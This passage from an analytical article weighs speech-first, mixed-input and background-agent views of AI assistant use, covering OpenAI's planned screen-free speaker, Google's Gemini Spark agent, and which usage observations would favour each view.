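OpenAI's device would test the speech-first view more directly, but it is not on sale yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is developing it with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a Bloomberg report describing it as a "screen-free smart speaker" and a new type of home computer. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026), it will be shaped like a doughnut, about the size of a hockey puck, and will probably cost $300 to $400. It will have moving parts and a battery, so people can carry it around the house.

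These details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and could change. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had settled on the design, but Apple is suing OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026) says OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027. No news of an unveiling had turned up by early December.

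Even this device wouldn't rely on speech alone. It is supposed to have a camera and other sensors, so a user could presumably hold up a letter and ask what it means. OpenAI would be dropping the screen but keeping visual input. That is a narrower and more reasonable bet than expecting speech to replace everything else, since showing something is often quicker than describing it.

### Would background agents make people talk less?

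Agents such as Spark would replace some repeated requests. Suppose a father asks Gemini every school day, about 20 times a month, whether there is any news from his children's school. Google suggests having Spark watch the inbox instead and send a daily digest with any deadlines. If he needs one request to set this up and two to correct it, he makes 3 requests in the first month instead of 20, and perhaps none after that. He hardly speaks to Gemini but gets at least as much help from it.

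Google's 63% figure would barely reflect such a change, because the father would still count as a voice user in any month when he asked one thing aloud. A count of requests would reflect it, but the drop could make a successful agent look like a product people had lost interest in.

Agents can also create conversation. Google designed Spark to ask before high-stakes actions, such as spending money or sending an email, and the user has to answer each time. Since August, Google has also let people give Spark tasks by talking in Gemini Live. If delegating becomes that easy, people may delegate things they would never have asked about before.

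There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger. Requests per Gemini user roughly tripled in the year to May 2026, but Spark launched only at the end of that period. It went first to testers and was due to reach US subscribers to Google's most expensive plan a week later. By the end of July it was available worldwide, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026). In its August post about a billion users, Google did not say how many people let Gemini carry out actions in other apps.

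### Which observations would favour each view?

The most useful observations would follow the same people over time and cover situations in which they could have chosen another way to ask.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech first | People speak most of their requests even when they are alone with a keyboard in reach, and listen to the answers without looking at a screen | Speaker owners who get Gemini still ask mainly for music and timers a year later |
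| Mixed input | Many people regularly use two or more kinds of input within a single task | People use several kinds of input over a month but keep to one in nearly every task |
| Background agents | Gemini completes more tasks per user while people make fewer requests | Completed tasks and requests keep rising together |

The idea that people will mix voice and typing needs the strictest test, because almost any usage pattern will otherwise seem to confirm it. Someone who types at work and says "Hey Google" in the kitchen uses both, but may simply have two separate habits. Google could count how many threads contain both typed and spoken turns, and check whether people switch because it helps or because Gemini misheard them.

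Sales of OpenAI's speaker will be a weaker test of the speech-first view than they seem, because some people will buy it out of curiosity and owners will have to talk to it, as it has no screen. A better test would be how often owners ask it something and then finish the task on their phones.
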